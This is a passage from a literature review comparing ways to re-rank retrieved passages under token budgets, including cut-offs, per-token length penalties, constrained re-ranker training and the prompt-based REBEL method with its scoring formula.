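Lin, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Fishing for Answers*, make length the constraint. Their system answers questions about government documents by choosing the set of passages with the highest total relevance that fits a token budget, for example 32,000 tokens. On 1,000 questions, its answers scored an average of 87.5 out of 100, compared with 81.0 when it always used the top five passages. The budget probably allowed much more text than five passages contain, so the gain may come from reading more rather than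 choosing better. Removing passages about the wrong year or place raised the score to 91.0. When a language model also cropped the remaining passages, the score fell to 89.0, so some of the cropped text was probably useful.

A tight length limit can exclude the wording needed for an answer. Bala (2026), in *Recall Is Not Enough*, gave a language model only 160 tokens of evidence for questions that require facts from several documents. In 27% of the cases where the retriever had found every necessary document, the selected text still lacked the answer's exact wording. The model's answers in those cases scored 0.20 on word overlap with the correct answer, compared with 0.61 when the wording was present.

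### Rivals that need no constrained training

Hounie and colleagues believe that length-aware re-ranking is a new task. That is plausible if the task means training a re-ranker to prefer short passages, but other researchers had already shortened what the language model reads. *List-aware Reranking-Truncation Joint Model for Search and Retrieval-augmented Generation* (2024) describes a model that reorders the passages and decides where to cut off the list. Answers generated from its lists were more accurate than those generated from a fixed list of 20 passages, at a similar list length.

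The simplest alternative is a cut-off, which adds passages in order of relevance until the budget runs out. In Bala's main test, the cut-off scored 0.400 on word overlap. Choosing each snippet by how much relevance and new information it added per token scored 0.451 and used slightly fewer tokens. Compressing the text with a separate model scored 0.326. But a hand-written rule that favoured new query terms and different documents matched the per-token method in most other settings, so a team may not need a complex selection method.

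Another alternative is a weighted score, such as relevance minus c for every token. In the invented example, c = 0.02 turns the original scores of 4, 2 and 0 into 2 for the relevant passage, −1.2 for the long irrelevant one and −0.8 for the short one. This produces the same order as the constrained training without changing the model. Any c between about 0.017 and 0.067 works for this query, but the range varies between queries, so a single c may not suit them all. *When Knowledge Is Not Free* (2026) uses a score of this kind for evidence that has a price, and found by search that a cost weight of 0.1 worked best. *AdaGReS* (2025) calculates a different weight, between relevance and redundancy, from the candidates and the token budget, which avoids a manual search.

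Hounie and colleagues did not test a cut-off or a length penalty on the scores of a trained re-ranker. Their fixed penalty applies during training, and their other baselines consider only relevance. The test would take little work, because it needs only monoBERT's existing scores and a held-out set for choosing c. Until someone runs it, the 9% saving is not evidence that shorter passages require constrained training.

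### Criteria written in a prompt

A language model can also do the re-ranking itself, following written criteria. LeVine and Varjavand (2025), in *Relevance Isn't All You Need*, call their version REBEL, for "rerank beyond relevance". Its one-turn form uses a fixed prompt. The model scores each document from 0 to 10 for relevance and discards those below 3. It then scores the rest from 0 to 5 on depth, diversity of perspectives, clarity, authoritativeness and recency, and ranks them by

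relevance + 0.5 · (sum of the five other scores)

The two-turn form adds a step in which the language model reads the query, infers suitable criteria and writes the re-ranking prompt. The worked example in the instructions lists recency, authoritativeness and specificity as criteria for a question about treatments for back pain.

Together, the secondary criteria can contribute up to 12.5 points, more than relevance can. A document with a relevance of 4 and a score of 4 on every secondary criterion gets 14 points, while one with a relevance of 9 and a score of 1 on each of the others gets 11.5. The only numerical limit is a minimum relevance of 3. All the experiments used weights of 0.5, which were not tuned.

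LeVine and Varjavand tested REBEL on 107 questions about AI research papers, running each method ten times. GPT-4o ranked the documents and wrote the answers. GPT-4 judged what share of the retrieved text was relevant and how closely each answer matched a reference answer. Re-rankers that considered only relevance retrieved more relevant text than no re-ranker did, but led to worse answers. Both forms of REBEL improved on having no re-ranker by both measures, and the two-turn form did best but took longer. LeVine and Varjavand acknowledge that a single set of questions may not represent other uses.

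REBEL is not a way to save tokens. Its criteria do not include length, and the documents were split into chunks of about 2,000 tokens, so their lengths varied little. The language model also has to read every candidate before ranking it, which takes far more computation than reading an extra 35 tokens in the final prompt.

LeVine and Varjavand suggest adding safety criteria, such as whether a document contains harmful instructions, shows bias or makes claims that a reader can verify. They argue that this would work with any language model and that people could inspect the criteria in the prompt, but they did not test the idea. With the present formula, a perfect safety score adds only 2.5 points, so a harmful document would still outrank a safe one if its relevance were 3 points higher and the other scores were equal. In the two-turn form, the language model might also omit safety from the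 criteria for some queries. A minimum safety score, applied to every query like the minimum for relevance, would address both problems, but a team would first have to check the model's safety scores against human labels.
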